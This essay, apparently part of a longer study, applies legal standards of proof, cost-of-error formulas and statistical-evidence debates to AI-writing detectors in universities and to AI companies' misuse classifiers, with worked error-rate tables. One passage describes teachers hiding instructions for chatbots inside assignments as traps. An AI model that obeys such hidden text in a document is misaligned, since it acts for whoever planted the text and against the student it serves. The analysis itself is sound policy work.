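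People can apply the same verbal standard differently. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) report that lawyers and laypeople understand "reasonable doubt" very differently, so one defendant may go to prison and another go free on nearly identical facts. Two instructors who promise to act only on "strong evidence" could differ just as much. A university that wants consistent decisions should publish a number or worked examples. It should also fix the standard before it sees a case, as the US Supreme Court requires of American courts.

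### From the costs of error to a percentage

The law professor John Kaplan published the best-known derivation of a standard of proof from the costs of error in 1968. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* counts the article among the seminal works that applied decision theory to trials. Kaplan's formula, which the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence describes, uses only the ratio between the harm of a false finding of guilt and the harm of a false finding of innocence. In the notation used here:

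convict if p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + M ÷ W)

This is the expected-cost rule in the form that doctors use.

Kaplan also recognised that a penalty can be too severe even for a guilty defendant. Convicting then does harm whether or not the person is guilty, so M is negative and no probability of guilt justifies a conviction. If a school's only penalty for an AI-written paragraph were expulsion, an instructor who thought this excessive might ignore even conclusive evidence. The remedy would be a lighter penalty, since better evidence would not change the instructor's decision.

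In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Justice Harlan cited Kaplan in a separate opinion and wrote that society considers it far worse to convict an innocent man than to let a guilty man go free, but he did not say how much worse.

The traditional ten-to-one ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote, "Better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer." Lawyers learn this ratio early in law school, according to *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997). If a wrongful conviction does ten times as much harm as a wrongful acquittal, Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, which is close to the federal judges' average for reasonable doubt.

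### A ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

Blackstone's sentence compares numbers of people, however, rather than the harms that Kaplan's formula weighs. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that the same standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well the evidence separates guilty from innocent people and on how many of the accused are guilty. A court with a 91% standard therefore won't necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts.

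Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays with the detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones, and acts on a flag only when the probability of AI writing is at least 91%.

| Base rate | Flags that are right | AI essays missed | Human essays wrongly flagged | Misses per wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93% | 200 | 300 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 99% | 450 | 50 | 9 |

Flags meet the standard at base rates of 90% and 40%. At 90%, the ratio of missed guilty students to punished innocent ones is close to Blackstone's. At 40%, the school punishes more innocent students than it misses guilty ones, although it considers each wrongful finding ten times as bad as a miss. At 10%, only 68% of flags would be right, too few to meet the standard, so the school would act on none of them. It would punish no innocent students but miss all 1,000 AI essays.

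DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to aim for a particular ratio of errors. At the 40% base rate, the school could reach ten misses per wrongful finding by releasing 2,800 students whom the detector had correctly flagged. It would then have 3,000 misses and still 300 wrongful findings, which matches Blackstone's ratio but helps no innocent students. A university that wants to protect innocent students should therefore limit the risk to each of them, or state how it weighs the harms, instead of promising a ratio of errors.

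### Does favouring the accused protect innocent people?

Some legal scholars doubt that a strict standard serves even innocent people. The philosopher Larry Laudan argues in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) that the law's focus on false convictions is too narrow, because innocent people also risk becoming victims of crime, and a standard that acquits more criminals may increase that risk. He and Ronald Allen made a similar case in *Deadly Dilemmas* (2008). According to Kaplow, Laudan's figures suggest that a person is orders of magnitude more likely to suffer a violent crime than to be falsely convicted of one.

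That comparison does not by itself justify a lower standard. The relevant figure is how many crimes a lower standard would prevent, and the perpetrators of many crimes never go to trial. Laudan also proposed requiring only clear and convincing evidence against defendants with earlier felony convictions. *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* objects that the US constitution forbids this, and that Laudan offers no persuasive way to weigh the two errors.

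Laudan's argument applies more strongly to AI companies than to schools, because an attacker a company misses may kill innocent people. But a company still needs to know how many attacks a lower threshold would prevent, and the total number of attacks is a poor guide to that.

Epps (2015) argues in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* that favouring the accused could leave innocent defendants worse off. Blackstone's principle became popular when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and its modern defenders usually consider the harm an error does in a single case. Epps considers how the whole system would respond. If convictions become harder to obtain, legislators may lengthen sentences to maintain deterrence, and innocent people who are still convicted will serve those longer sentences. If crime rises, the police will make more arrests, which creates more opportunities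 to convict the wrong person.

Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, reply that Epps counts mainly the harmful side effects of a strict standard. Such a standard also discourages prosecutors from charging some innocent people, and a charge does serious harm even if it ends in acquittal. They add that longer sentences may reduce crime. They also cite psychological research suggesting that whether someone goes to prison affects their later wellbeing much more than how long they stay. If a strict standard cuts an innocent person's risk of prison by a quarter and lengthens the sentence in proportion, that person is still better off.

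Epps later accepted much of this criticism. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, he concedes that his analysis of the side effects was incomplete and one-sided, and says it would be premature to change the justice system based on it. He still argues that an intuition about one defendant is a poor guide to designing a system that handles thousands.

Schools can make the same trade. A university that raises its standard of proof and compensates by expelling everyone it finds guilty might do more harm to the few innocent students it still punishes. The benefit that Bronsteen and Masur describe also applies to schools. The Australian students who reported extreme anxiety during investigations would have avoided it if their universities had never opened their cases. A strict threshold for opening a case therefore protects innocent students better than one that applies only at the final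 hearing.

### The expected sanction

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, raises a more basic objection. The standard of proof affects how people behave before any case arises, and a court that asks how likely the defendant is to be guilty ignores this effect. Lowering the standard deters some people from doing harm, but it also leads others to give up legitimate activity for fear of being wrongly punished (called "chilling"). Kaplow argues that the best threshold for punishing past conduct balances these two effects and may have almost nothing to do with the probability that the accused is guilty.

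In Kaplow's model, people act when the benefit to them exceeds the expected sanction, which is the product of three factors:

expected sanction = chance of scrutiny × chance of an adverse finding after scrutiny × size of the sanction

Suppose a school checks half of all essays and imposes a penalty of 400 units. If it finds against 50% of the AI-written essays it checks, a student who cheats faces an expected sanction of 50% × 50% × 400 = 100. If it also finds against 5% of the human-written essays it checks, an honest student faces an expected sanction of 50% × 5% × 400 = 10. If the school lowers its threshold slightly and these rates rise to 55% and 6%, the expected sanctions rise to 110 and 12, the figures Kaplow uses to explain the model.

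Raising the expected sanction for misuse from 100 to 110 deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from misuse. Those who would gain less were already deterred, and those who would gain more will continue. If each act does 300 units of harm to others and gives the person who would commit it a benefit of about 105, society gains about 195 from each deterred act.

Lowering the threshold also leads innocent people to give up activity that is worth between 10 and 12 units to them, and society loses about 11 units for each person who does. The change is therefore worthwhile if it chills fewer than about 18 legitimate acts for each harmful act it deters.

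This exchange rate depends heavily on the expected sanctions people already face. If the expected sanction for innocent people rose from 60 to 62, each chilled act would lose about 61, and one deterred act would outweigh only about three chilled ones. If the expected sanction for misusers rose from 275 to 285, each deterred act would gain only about 20. Lowering the threshold therefore does less good and more harm when an operator already punishes severely.

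### Kaplow's condition for the best threshold

Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), sets out the condition mathematically. Rearranging it gives the likelihood ratio that a case exactly at the best cut-off should have:

likelihood ratio at the cut-off = (I × b) ÷ (G × (h − g))

I is the number of innocent people who would give up their activity if the expected sanction rose slightly, and b is what that activity is worth to each of them. G is the number of would-be misusers whom the same rise would deter. Each of them would otherwise cause harm h and gain g from the misuse.

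Kaplow's condition resembles the earlier expected-cost formula for the likelihood ratio needed, but it includes only people whose behaviour would change. The earlier formula uses the numbers of innocent and guilty people among all the cases checked. In Kaplow's model, a million students who would never consider cheating or change how they write affect the base rate but not the best threshold.

With the numbers above, b is 11 and h − g is 195. If equal numbers of innocent people and would-be misusers were close to changing their behaviour, the likelihood ratio at the best cut-off would be only 0.06, so the school should act on very weak evidence. At the example's threshold, each extra percentage point of false positives adds five points of detection, a likelihood ratio of 5. That threshold is the best one only if about 89 innocent people are close to changing their behaviour for every would-be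 misuser who is.

Kaplow's simpler model leaves out chilling by assuming that people choose between a harmful act and an innocent alternative that has no value of its own. False accusations then matter only because they weaken the incentive to behave well, since a student whom the school would punish anyway gains nothing by being honest. The best threshold in this model maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is Youden's rule. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* likewise argues that the common-law standard of proof may give people the strongest incentives to behave well, though it does not minimise errors. Youden's rule could therefore suit an operator that cares only about deterrence, but not one whose false flags discourage valuable work.

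Schools and companies can also change how often they check and how severely they punish. Suppose the school in the example checks every essay instead of half of them, and raises its threshold until it finds against 25% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. A cheat still faces an expected sanction of 100, but an honest student's falls from 10 to 4. Kaplow describes more enforcement and a lower standard of proof as substitutes in this sense, though more enforcement costs money and a lower standard causes more chilling. Raising the penalty can also compensate for a higher threshold, but each remaining mistake then does more harm to an innocent person.

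Kaplow's basic model leaves out that suffering. It assumes that sanctions cause society no net loss, which makes some sense for a fine, because someone else receives the money. But nobody gains when an investigation causes a student severe anxiety. Kaplow considers sanctions that do cause a net loss elsewhere and finds that they do not always favour a higher threshold, because a higher threshold can bring more people before the tribunal. A school that used the basic formula without adding this harm could therefore set its threshold too low or too high. The model also counts the misuser's own gain as a benefit to society, which Kaplow acknowledges is controversial. Excluding that gain would raise the benefit of deterring each act from 195 to 300.

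### How a stricter standard can produce more wrongful findings

A higher threshold reduces the risk to each innocent person who is checked, but it may also encourage more innocent people to do things that get them checked. Kaplow shows that this can increase the total number of wrongful findings. The invented figures below describe security researchers who could use an AI model to test computer defences, and attackers whose requests look similar.

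| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who use the model | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Attackers who use the model | 150 | 160 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| Researchers wrongly flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Attackers flagged | 135 | 128 |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 30% |

The stricter threshold halves each researcher's risk of being wrongly flagged, but the company wrongly flags three times as many researchers because their number has grown about sixfold. The classifier's likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 16, but attackers fall from 13% of these users to less than 3%, so the flags become less reliable. They no longer meet the preponderance standard, as they did before the change, because a flagged user is now more likely to be innocent than an attacker.

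If a company assumed that the base rate of attackers stayed the same under the stricter threshold, it would expect 71% of flags to be right, when only 30% are. It would have to estimate the base rate again after each change of threshold, once people had had time to respond.

The stricter threshold may still have been a good choice, even though wrongful flags rose. Five thousand more researchers are doing work they value enough to accept the remaining risk of being wrongly flagged. Whether this outweighs the ten additional attackers depends on how much damage those attackers do. A company that judged its classifier only by the number of false flags would prefer the looser threshold, even though most researchers have left under it.

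A stricter standard of proof can also increase wrongful findings when an institution investigates only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a university investigates 1,000 leaked exam questions a year and accuses an innocent student in 3% of cases. A stricter standard cuts this to 2%, but more students then risk leaking questions, and the number of leaks doubles to 2,000. The university now accuses 40 innocent students a year instead of 30. Bronsteen and Masur question whether such an increase in wrongdoing would happen in criminal justice, and it may not happen at universities either.

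The share of findings that are correct can be even more misleading than the number of wrongful findings. Kaplow imagines a city whose police ticket parked cars at random and whose court upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Since paying the meter gives no protection, nobody pays, and every ticket the court upholds is correct. A city that deterred nearly all violations would score much worse, because most of its few findings would be mistakes. GPTZero's flags on the admissions essays became more reliable only because more applicants used AI, which a programme that prohibits AI should not count as a success.

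### Chilled students and researchers

Students who fear a flag usually still have to write the essay, but they can write in a plainer or more awkward style, stop using a permitted editing tool, or spend hours documenting their work. Because the number of essays stays the same, a stricter threshold is unlikely to increase wrongful findings as it did among the security researchers. Courses that allow AI editing are an exception. If fewer students fear a flag, more may have AI polish their drafts, and Karr and colleagues found that detectors often flag such text.

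Chilling can also make a detector look better than it is. If honest students learn to avoid the phrases that trigger it, the false-positive rate falls, but those students write worse essays or spend time on precautions, and a school that measures only false flags would miss those harms.

Security and biology researchers have more choice. If they expect a refusal or a ban, they can ask a different company's model, use a freely downloadable one, or drop the question. Society loses little if they switch to an equally good model, but may lose a great deal if they abandon the work. Kaplow's basic model includes only the activity's value to the person who gives it up. If a security test is worth 11 units to the researcher and another 200 to the people whose computers it would protect, society loses 211 units for each chilled test. The net gain of 195 units from deterring one attack would then no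 longer outweigh the loss from even one chilled test.

The right rule also depends on what the company does about a flag. Kaplow distinguishes punishing past conduct from controlling future conduct, as a regulator does when it decides whether to approve a drug. When the aim is to control future conduct, the probability and the harms in the case at hand matter directly, as they do when a doctor chooses a treatment. The expected-cost rule therefore suits a refusal to answer a dangerous request, which prevents the harm that answer could do. A school's penalty for a finished essay works mainly through deterrence, so Kaplow's objection applies to it more strongly. A ban serves both purposes, because it stops the user's later requests and warns other people.

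In either setting, people respond to the risk they believe they face. AI companies keep their thresholds secret, so a cautious researcher may greatly overestimate the chance of losing an account. Lowering the actual false-positive rate would not reassure that researcher unless the company announced the change and the researcher believed it. The company could publish the false-positive rate for verified researchers without revealing the threshold, and publishing that rate would help honest users more than attackers.

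The 2026 surveys of British and Australian students show that many fear wrongful flags, but they don't show what students give up because of that fear. A stressed student may still write as before, and if students who were breaking the rules become more cautious, that counts as deterrence. OpenAI admits that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research, which gives researchers a reason to hold back, but this doesn't show how many do.

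The evidence for chilling is stronger in other fields. Kaplow cites a 2005 study that found American medical specialists avoiding procedures and patients with a high risk of lawsuits. This finding makes chilling plausible wherever mistakes can seriously harm the accused, but we can't assume the effect would be the same size among students or programmers.

An operator can measure how a small change in its threshold affects its detection and false-positive rates, as Jabarian and Imas did for commercial detectors. For AI misuse, nobody appears to have measured the other main quantities in Kaplow's model: how many honest students or researchers would abandon legitimate work if the risk of being flagged rose slightly, how much that work is worth, and how many would-be misusers the added risk would deter. Until someone does, a school or company can use the model to identify what a standard of proof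 leaves out, but not to calculate a threshold to use instead.

A university could announce different thresholds in otherwise similar courses and compare how much students use the permitted tools. It would also have to tell students the false-positive rates, because they can't respond to a change in risk that they don't know about. An AI company could run a similar trial with verified researchers and record whether those who face fewer false flags use its models for more of their work.

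## Whether a score alone can justify an accusation

Even if a detector is accurate enough for its flags to meet the balance of probabilities standard, a flagged student can object that nobody has shown what she herself did. Philosophers and lawyers have debated for decades whether the same objection holds in court cases where the only evidence is a statistic.

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the problem its best-known form in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid, and the organisers issued no tickets. They sue one spectator at random. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, just enough for the civil standard of proof. Yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win, and the same evidence would let them win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

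*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives a version of the Blue Bus case, which compares eyewitness testimony with statistical evidence. A bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as one of the Blue Bus Company's. A court would accept this testimony. If there were no witness but the company owned 70% of the buses in the area, the probability that one of its buses caused the harm would be the same, but a court would normally refuse to hold the company liable.

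The philosopher Martin Smith describes a real precedent for this case in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car. She could not identify the bus, but she sued Rapid Transit, the only company that ran a line on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her, saying that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim but were not enough.

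### What a bare statistic lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, looks for a causal link between the evidence and the alleged act. In Thomson's example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab operates six out of ten taxis. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would count as evidence, because the taxi's being red would explain the report. So would a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening, because it could explain the accident. The company's share of the town's taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it. This account is appealing because the evidence depends on what happened, so a correct verdict is more than a lucky guess.

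A detector score passes Thomson's test because a language model's choice of words would explain why an essay scored high, but the base rate fails it because other students' use of AI did nothing to produce this essay. The probability that a flagged student used AI depends on both. If AI wrote 90% of the essays in a course, a flag that is only three times as common on AI essays as on human ones gives a probability of 96%, and nearly all of the case against the student comes from her classmates' use of AI. If AI wrote 23% of the essays, the flag has to be 90 times as common on AI essays to give the same probability.

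Enoch and colleagues focus on what would have happened if the accused were innocent. They call a belief sensitive when the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who believes a lottery ticket has lost because the odds were a million to one would believe the same of the winning ticket. Someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper would probably have noticed a win, even if misprints leave the same one-in-a-million chance of error. Similarly, if another firm's bus had caused the harm, the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses, but the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus.

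They base their case for sensitivity on incentives, adapting an argument from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. They don't want courts to give up accuracy for the sake of a philosophical distinction. If 98% of a stadium's audience are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure alone, a spectator called John faces conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one.

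A good detector does much better by this standard. If it flags 90% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, most students can greatly reduce their risk of being flagged by writing their own work. But the 1% is an average, and the detector may flag a particular student's own writing 60% of the time because of her natural style. She gains little by writing unaided, and a flag on her essay is not sensitive to what she did. An instructor can't tell from the flag whether she is such a student. Smith objects more generally that whether evidence is sensitive depends on facts a court does not have, including whether the accused is guilty.

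Smith instead considers whether a mistake would need explaining. If a witness was wrong about the bus, something must have gone wrong. She may have lied or hallucinated, or another company's bus may have carried a Blue Bus logo. If the only evidence is that Blue Bus runs most of the buses, and the bus belonged to a smaller company, there is nothing to explain. Smith says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He proposes requiring normic support for a guilty verdict. Courts could require a minimum probability as well.

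A score alone appears to fail this requirement, however low the false-positive rate. The developer sets the threshold knowing that a small share of human texts will reach it even when the software works as intended. Smith finds the same weakness in a DNA "cold hit", where the police find a suspect only by searching a database. An innocent person's profile can match by chance. Some people write unusually predictably, which could explain a false flag but is much less remarkable than a witness hallucinating a bus. Smith applies the requirement to all the evidence together, so a score could still strengthen a case that has other support.

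In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a verdict requires knowledge, but that this can be knowledge of a probability. In a civil case, the court must know that the defendant is probably liable. A court that has only a statistic doesn't know even this, because it hasn't ruled out that the defendant is an exception. This explains why bare statistics seem inadequate even under the civil standard, which tolerates mistakes. On this account, before accusing a student, an instructor would have to rule out that the detector had flagged the student's own writing.

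In *The Question of AI Detection*, Webb-Davies describes such a person, a colleague at Oxford who is neurodivergent and learned English as an additional language. She used ChatGPT for two years to learn academic phrasing. The detector Winston AI gave 0% to an essay from before she used AI, but its scores for her later essays rose as her English improved, although she had written them herself. This is one person's account of one detector, but an instructor could investigate the possibility it describes.

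### The case for relying on probability

People who think a high probability is enough can point out that an innocent person mainly wants to avoid a wrongful finding. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. In one, courts convict only when they know that the accused is guilty, while in the other they rely on less respectable evidence but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues consider choosing the first system fetishism. By the same reasoning, if relying on professors' judgement led to wrongful findings against one honest student in 50, and relying on a detector did so for one in 1,000, honest students would have good reason to prefer the detector. Smith admits to having no full account of why the law should care about normic support.

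The boundary between statistical and individual evidence is also unclear. The philosopher Ross notes that the literature has no clear definition of statistical evidence, and that a court could estimate an eyewitness's chance of error from the record of similar witnesses. In another paper, Ross rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics and argues for reconsidering the usual intuition about the Blue Bus case.

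As evidence, a text-detector score falls somewhere between the witness's testimony and the market-share figure. It is based on the student's own essay, but the software would give the same score to an identical text by anyone else. The score is direct evidence of how closely the essay resembles AI writing, but inferring from it whether the student used AI requires error rates measured on other people's texts.

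The incentive argument gives schools a practical reason to require more than a minimum probability, even if they reject the theories of knowledge. Schools could also require a minimum likelihood ratio for the evidence about the particular essay. A school that required a ratio of at least 20 would not act on the weak flag in the course where 90% used AI, despite the 96% probability, so honest students would still have a reason to write their own work.

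### Which group does the student belong to?

To calculate a probability from error rates, a school must choose a reference class, the group whose rates it applies to the student. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays. Across a college, AI wrote 10% of essays, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. One flagged student writes in a second language, and the false-positive rate for such students is 5%. She is also taking a course in which AI wrote 2% of the essays.

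| Base rate used | False-positive rate of 1% (whole college) | False-positive rate of 5% (second-language writers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (whole college) | 91% | 67% |
| 2% (her course) | 65% | 27% |

Each figure is correct for some group she belongs to, but only three of the four meet the balance of probabilities standard. The narrowest group usually describes her best, but it has the least data, and a group containing only her has none until somebody tests her writing. Eyewitnesses present the same problem, because a witness who is 70% reliable in general may be much less reliable at night.

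Quoting the college-wide rate to a decimal place doesn't remove this uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can express legal probabilities as intervals when exact figures aren't available. Here the interval would run from 27% to 91%, which is too wide to support a finding. If every reasonable choice of group gave at least 95%, the school wouldn't need to decide which group to use.

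### The argument that scores never meet the standard

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that schools should not use detectors at all, mainly because nobody can check a score against the truth in a real case. A correct flag and a false one therefore look the same.

They add that no one can calculate the probability that a flag is right without knowing how many students used AI. They conclude that scores cannot meet the balance of probabilities, even when combined with AI-like phrases, a change in writing style, missing drafts or a confession under pressure. Some universities take a similar position. Webb-Davies reports that Oxford does not endorse any detector for academic decisions, and the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) says its educators have never had access to one.

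The objection that a detector's result can't be checked against the truth would apply to most court verdicts too. Courts need a standard of proof because they usually can't make that check. They also need to know how often a kind of evidence misleads, and testing detectors on texts that people certainly wrote can show this for detectors. Bassett and colleagues doubt that older texts still represent how students write, but that is a reason to add recent supervised writing to the tests, which can still estimate the false-positive rate.

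A school also doesn't need to know the exact base rate. Bassett and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. At those rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong once the base rate exceeds about 1.1%, and a school could tell from the share of papers flagged whether the base rate was well above that.

Courts also accept evidence whose strength depends on probabilities. Smith cites American convictions that rested on little more than a DNA cold hit, though other such prosecutions ended in acquittals or reversals. Another American court held the rental company Hertz responsible for a truck because it was yellow and carried the Hertz logo, and Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical, because it would arguably need explaining if someone else owned a truck with the Hertz logo. A chance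 DNA match is also usually far less likely than a detector's false flag, so the DNA convictions are a weak precedent for acting on a text score.

If the balance of probabilities requires only a probability above 50%, Bassett and colleagues are wrong that scores can never meet it. Their conclusion is easier to defend if the standard also requires evidence that rules out an ordinary false flag, as Smith and Moss propose. Their stronger point is that students often write with AI, which a course may allow, instead of having it write for them.

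### Confirmation that is not independent

An instructor who sees a flag may run a second detector. Bassett and colleagues compare this to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis, because people who use the same mistaken method may all agree. The second detector adds less evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose two detectors each flag 90% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, so that one flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. If their errors are unrelated, two flags have a ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. If they always flag the same essays, the ratio stays at 90. Suppose instead that, among the essays the first detector flags, the second flags 95% of the AI ones and 40% of the human ones. The second flag multiplies the ratio by only 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, which raises it to about 214.

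A second detector can add evidence, so the phrenology comparison is too harsh if it means otherwise. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors each wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts, and 11.9% of the abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. That figure would have been about 1% if the detectors had all made the same errors and about 21% if their errors had been unrelated, so the errors overlapped only partly. A school would have to measure the overlap for its own pair of products before counting the second flag as further evidence. If the second detector disagrees with the first, as two did in Newby's case, at least one of them is wrong.

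Courts have also mistaken related evidence for independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the 1964 Los Angeles robbery case against Janet and Malcolm Collins, in which an expert witness multiplied the frequencies of several features that the couple shared with the robbers. The witness calculated a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all, but treated a beard and a moustache as unrelated, although men who have one often have the other. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

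Searching a flagged essay for AI-like phrases has the same weakness, because the detector may already have reacted to them. Bassett and colleagues mention a GPTZero list of phrases common in AI writing that includes "therefore" and "in conclusion", which also appear in many human essays. An instructor who looks only for such phrases will probably find some and may overlook personal details that suggest the student wrote the essay.

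Comparing the essay with a chatbot's answer to the same question is not much better, since the shared question makes the answers similar. Bassett and colleagues also warn against asking a chatbot whether it wrote the essay, because language models can't reliably recognise their own output.

### Evidence about the student's own work

Useful corroborating evidence would look different if the student had written the essay herself. A version history that shows an argument developing over several days is evidence that she did. But Bassett and colleagues and the University of Sydney warn that AI tools can now produce drafts and revision histories, so a convincing history is weaker evidence than it used to be.

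A missing history proves even less, because many honest students don't keep one. If 60% of students who misuse AI and 30% of honest students have no drafts to show, the absence of drafts has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Both sources say a school that wants drafts must tell students so in the assignment instructions. Otherwise it would be penalising them for not keeping records they didn't know they needed.

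An oral examination can test whether a student understands the essay, so it can catch misuse that a detector would miss. Webb-Davies imagines one student who dictates sophisticated ideas and lets AI phrase them, and another who takes ideas from AI without thinking and rewrites them by hand. A detector is more likely to flag the first student, but an oral examination is more likely to expose the second. Because the two methods measure different things, a poor performance in an oral examination adds more evidence to a flag than a second detector does. The result is still not proof either way, because anxiety can make an honest student perform badly and a dishonest one can study an AI-written essay beforehand.

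The timing of the oral examination affects the student's rights. Bassett and colleagues accept that a teacher may require students to discuss their work as part of the assessment, and may fail those who refuse. They say a student has a right to silence once an investigation begins. They are less consistent about what silence proves, since they call a refusal to discuss one's own work strong evidence but also say it should not count against a student under investigation. A school can avoid this problem by scheduling a short oral examination for everyone before a detector flags anyone.

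Invented references are stronger evidence, because an honest student is unlikely to make up a title, authors and a digital identifier for a source that doesn't exist. They are also largely independent of the detector's score. But if the course allows students to search for sources with AI, a false reference may come from a careless search rather than forbidden AI drafting. Bassett and colleagues point out that the school doesn't have to settle this, because submitting fabricated references is misconduct however the student produced them. Real references don't clear a student, since many AI tools can now find and cite real sources.

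Some teachers hide an instruction for chatbots in the assignment. One American university suggests asking for a metaphor that connects photosynthesis with the Braves winning the 1957 World Series. A student is very unlikely to write that by chance, so it would meet even Smith's requirement. Bassett and colleagues reject such traps because they rely on deception and damage trust. The trap can also catch an innocent student whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud as part of the assignment.

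Bassett and colleagues say that a confession after a flag does not show that the detector works, and they are right that a few confessions can't establish its error rate. But a confession can still be evidence about the essay in question. If a student freely hands over the chat in which AI wrote the essay, that is excellent evidence, and much stronger than an admission made because the school offers a lighter penalty.

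An instructor can also test the detector on the student's other writing. If it flags several recent texts she wrote under supervision, a flag on her essay is very weak evidence that she used AI. If it flags none of them, the school has some evidence that her style is not the cause, although timed writing may differ from coursework. The texts have to be recent, because the oldest essay by Webb-Davies's colleague scored 0%, and a school comparing against it would have wrongly concluded that her style could not explain the later flags.

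### When the reviewer can read the conversation

When an AI company's reviewer reads a flagged request for code to break into a hospital's network, the request is about as good evidence as a video of a gatecrasher climbing the fence. If the account holder did not send the request, there must be some explanation, such as a stolen password or a colleague using the same account.

The problem of bare statistics can return when the reviewer has to judge intent. Suppose 80% of the people who send a certain kind of request are attackers and the rest are security testers. A company that bans every sender on that basis treats the testers like the rodeo spectators who paid. Like John, they can avoid the sanction only by staying away. A second classifier that reads the same words would not solve this.

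The reviewer therefore needs evidence that separates this user from others who ask the same thing. A signed contract to test the hospital's network would support the user's innocence, while earlier messages about demanding a ransom would support the accusation. A stated profession is weak evidence, because an attacker can claim to be a security tester. Verifying the user's employer provides stronger evidence, but does not show that the employer authorised this test.

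The company may not need this evidence to refuse the request. Enoch and colleagues note that relying on statistics may not seem suspicious at all when someone is taking precautions against harm. A refusal can be such a precaution because it withholds dangerous help without accusing the user of being an attacker, whereas a permanent ban for attempted hacking does accuse them.

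## How errors build up over many checks of one person

A 1% false-positive rate applies to each essay, but a student may hand in 40 essays during a degree, and a software developer may send an AI model 1,000 requests in a month. Each check is another chance to flag the same innocent person.

Let f be the false-positive rate per check. One check leaves an innocent person unflagged with probability 1 − f. If errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, N checks all leave the person unflagged with probability (1 − f)^N. Therefore:

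chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)^N

A student who submits 40 essays to a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. For the developer, a realistic rate is 0.05% per request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety system at Anthropic flagged that share of queries for refusal in December 2025. Over 1,000 requests, the developer's chance of at least one false flag is 39%, which is higher than the student's even though the error rate per check is 20 times lower.

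A school that wants its detector to flag no more than 1% of honest students over a whole degree needs a false positive rate of about 0.025% per essay, or one in 4,000. To be reasonably sure the rate is that low, it would have to run the detector on about 12,000 human-written essays without getting a single flag.

One flag on a long record is therefore weak evidence, and two are not much stronger. About 6% of honest students would collect two or more flags across 40 essays. If a university recorded every flag as an offence and could expel students for a second offence, as at Adelphi, about one honest student in 16 would risk expulsion.

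### Requiring several flags

An operator can wait for several flags before acting against a person. The table shows the effect on the innocent developer and on two misusers, one who sends ten harmful requests and one who sends three. The classifier has a 60% chance of detecting each harmful request, and all errors are independent.

| Flags required | Innocent developer, 1,000 requests | Misuser, 10 harmful requests | Misuser, 3 harmful requests |
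|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 2 | 9% | 99.8% | 65% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 99% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 83% | 0% |

Requiring three flags instead of one cuts the developer's risk by a factor of 27. The company still catches almost every misuser who keeps trying, but it misses most of those who need only a few answers. A multiple-flag rule therefore suits spam or fraud, which take many requests, better than weapons questions, where one answer could cause the harm. The company can still refuse each flagged request while it waits for more evidence about the account.

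The rule should also count only flags from a set period or a set number of requests. If the developer's flags never expire, the chance of having at least five rises from 0.02% after 1,000 requests to 56% after 10,000. The company would have to raise the threshold to 15 flags to bring the chance back to 0.02%. The threshold only has to triple when requests increase tenfold because chance variation in the number of flags grows more slowly than the expected number.

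Counting flags across a whole organisation creates the same problem. A firm with 60 such developers, roughly the number of Claude accounts Belo had, would collect about 30 false flags a month. Practically every innocent firm of that size would exceed a limit of five flags.

### When the same people trigger the classifier repeatedly

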